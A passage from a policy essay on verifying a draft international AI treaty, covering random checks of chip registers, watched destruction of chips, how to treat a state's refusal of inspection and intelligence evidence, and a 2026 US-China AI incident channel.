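Inspectors could do this with a register and random checks. If they looked for 300 randomly chosen chips from the register and found them all, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were missing. But in a country with a million chips, 1 per cent is 10,000, enough to break the draft's limit in a day and a half. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1,000 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 and find every one. These checks would not detect smuggled chips that were never registered.

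The draft AI treaty forbids members from destroying AI chips unless inspectors are watching, and it counts even a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A similar rule would have helped Iraq, which destroyed its weapons unobserved. A government that wanted to abandon a secret AI project might still be tempted to do the same with its chips, so the treaty regime should also promise lenient treatment to states that come forward and let inspectors watch.

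Much of the technology is not ready. According to the paper, determined states could probably get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers have made substantial progress. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could start almost immediately, but they are more likely to expose guilt than to prove innocence, because employees who say that nothing happened may be telling the truth or may be afraid. For now, an accused state would have to clear itself mostly by letting inspectors in.

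### Secrets, refusals and escapes

Intelligence agencies often cannot share their best evidence without exposing a source. Under the graded scheme, they could get an answer to a question without sharing it. To get an inspection, they could show it to the panel in private, much as the United States showed its satellite pictures to the IAEA's board in 1993. The inspectors would then collect their own evidence, so the original source could stay secret. An agency that refused to show its evidence even to a few vetted judges could not use it to justify force. This rule would sometimes protect a guilty state, but without it, claims from a source like Curveball could lead to war because nobody was allowed to question him.

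*Verifying International Agreements on AI* observes that when a state refuses an inspection, enforcers could presume it is guilty of the underlying violation, or could make the refusal itself a violation. The second approach is safer, because a state with nothing to hide about AI may refuse in order to protect other military secrets.

A refusal to allow an inspection is stronger evidence of guilt when fewer innocent states would refuse. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an accused state is guilty, and that 90 per cent of guilty states would refuse. If 60 per cent of innocent states would also refuse, to protect secrets, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to 14 per cent. If good safeguards for those secrets meant that only 10 per cent of innocent states refused, a refusal would raise it to 50 per cent. Protecting the accused state's secrets therefore makes a refusal much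 stronger evidence against it, though still not enough to justify an attack.

The most serious objection to a demanding standard of evidence is that it gives violators time. North Korea kept its suspected waste sites closed, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI project might need far less time. The draft treaty sets no deadline for the Council to decide on an inspection, and the accused state gets additional time to explain itself and open the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention is not much faster, since up to four and a half days can pass between inspectors arriving in the country and entering the site.

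The graded scheme deals with some of this by making early responses easy to trigger. A temporary shutdown needs no more proof about the site than an inspection does, so a high standard for force would not leave a suspicious site running. A shutdown order would not help if the state ignored it or if nobody had found the site. The members would then have to choose between acting on evidence that might be wrong and accepting the risk.

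### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments took a small step towards such a procedure in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

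In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The governments were still developing the channel then, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

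The channel may carry little information at first. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies but divides responsibility among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect it to take a long time to reach binding agreements that each side can verify.

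Neither published statement mentions inspections, standards of proof or anyone to settle a dispute. If both governments agreed, they could still use the channel for the confidential questions that begin the graded scheme. An American official who suspected a Chinese data centre could then ask about it privately before the suspicion reached the press, but China would have no duty to answer.
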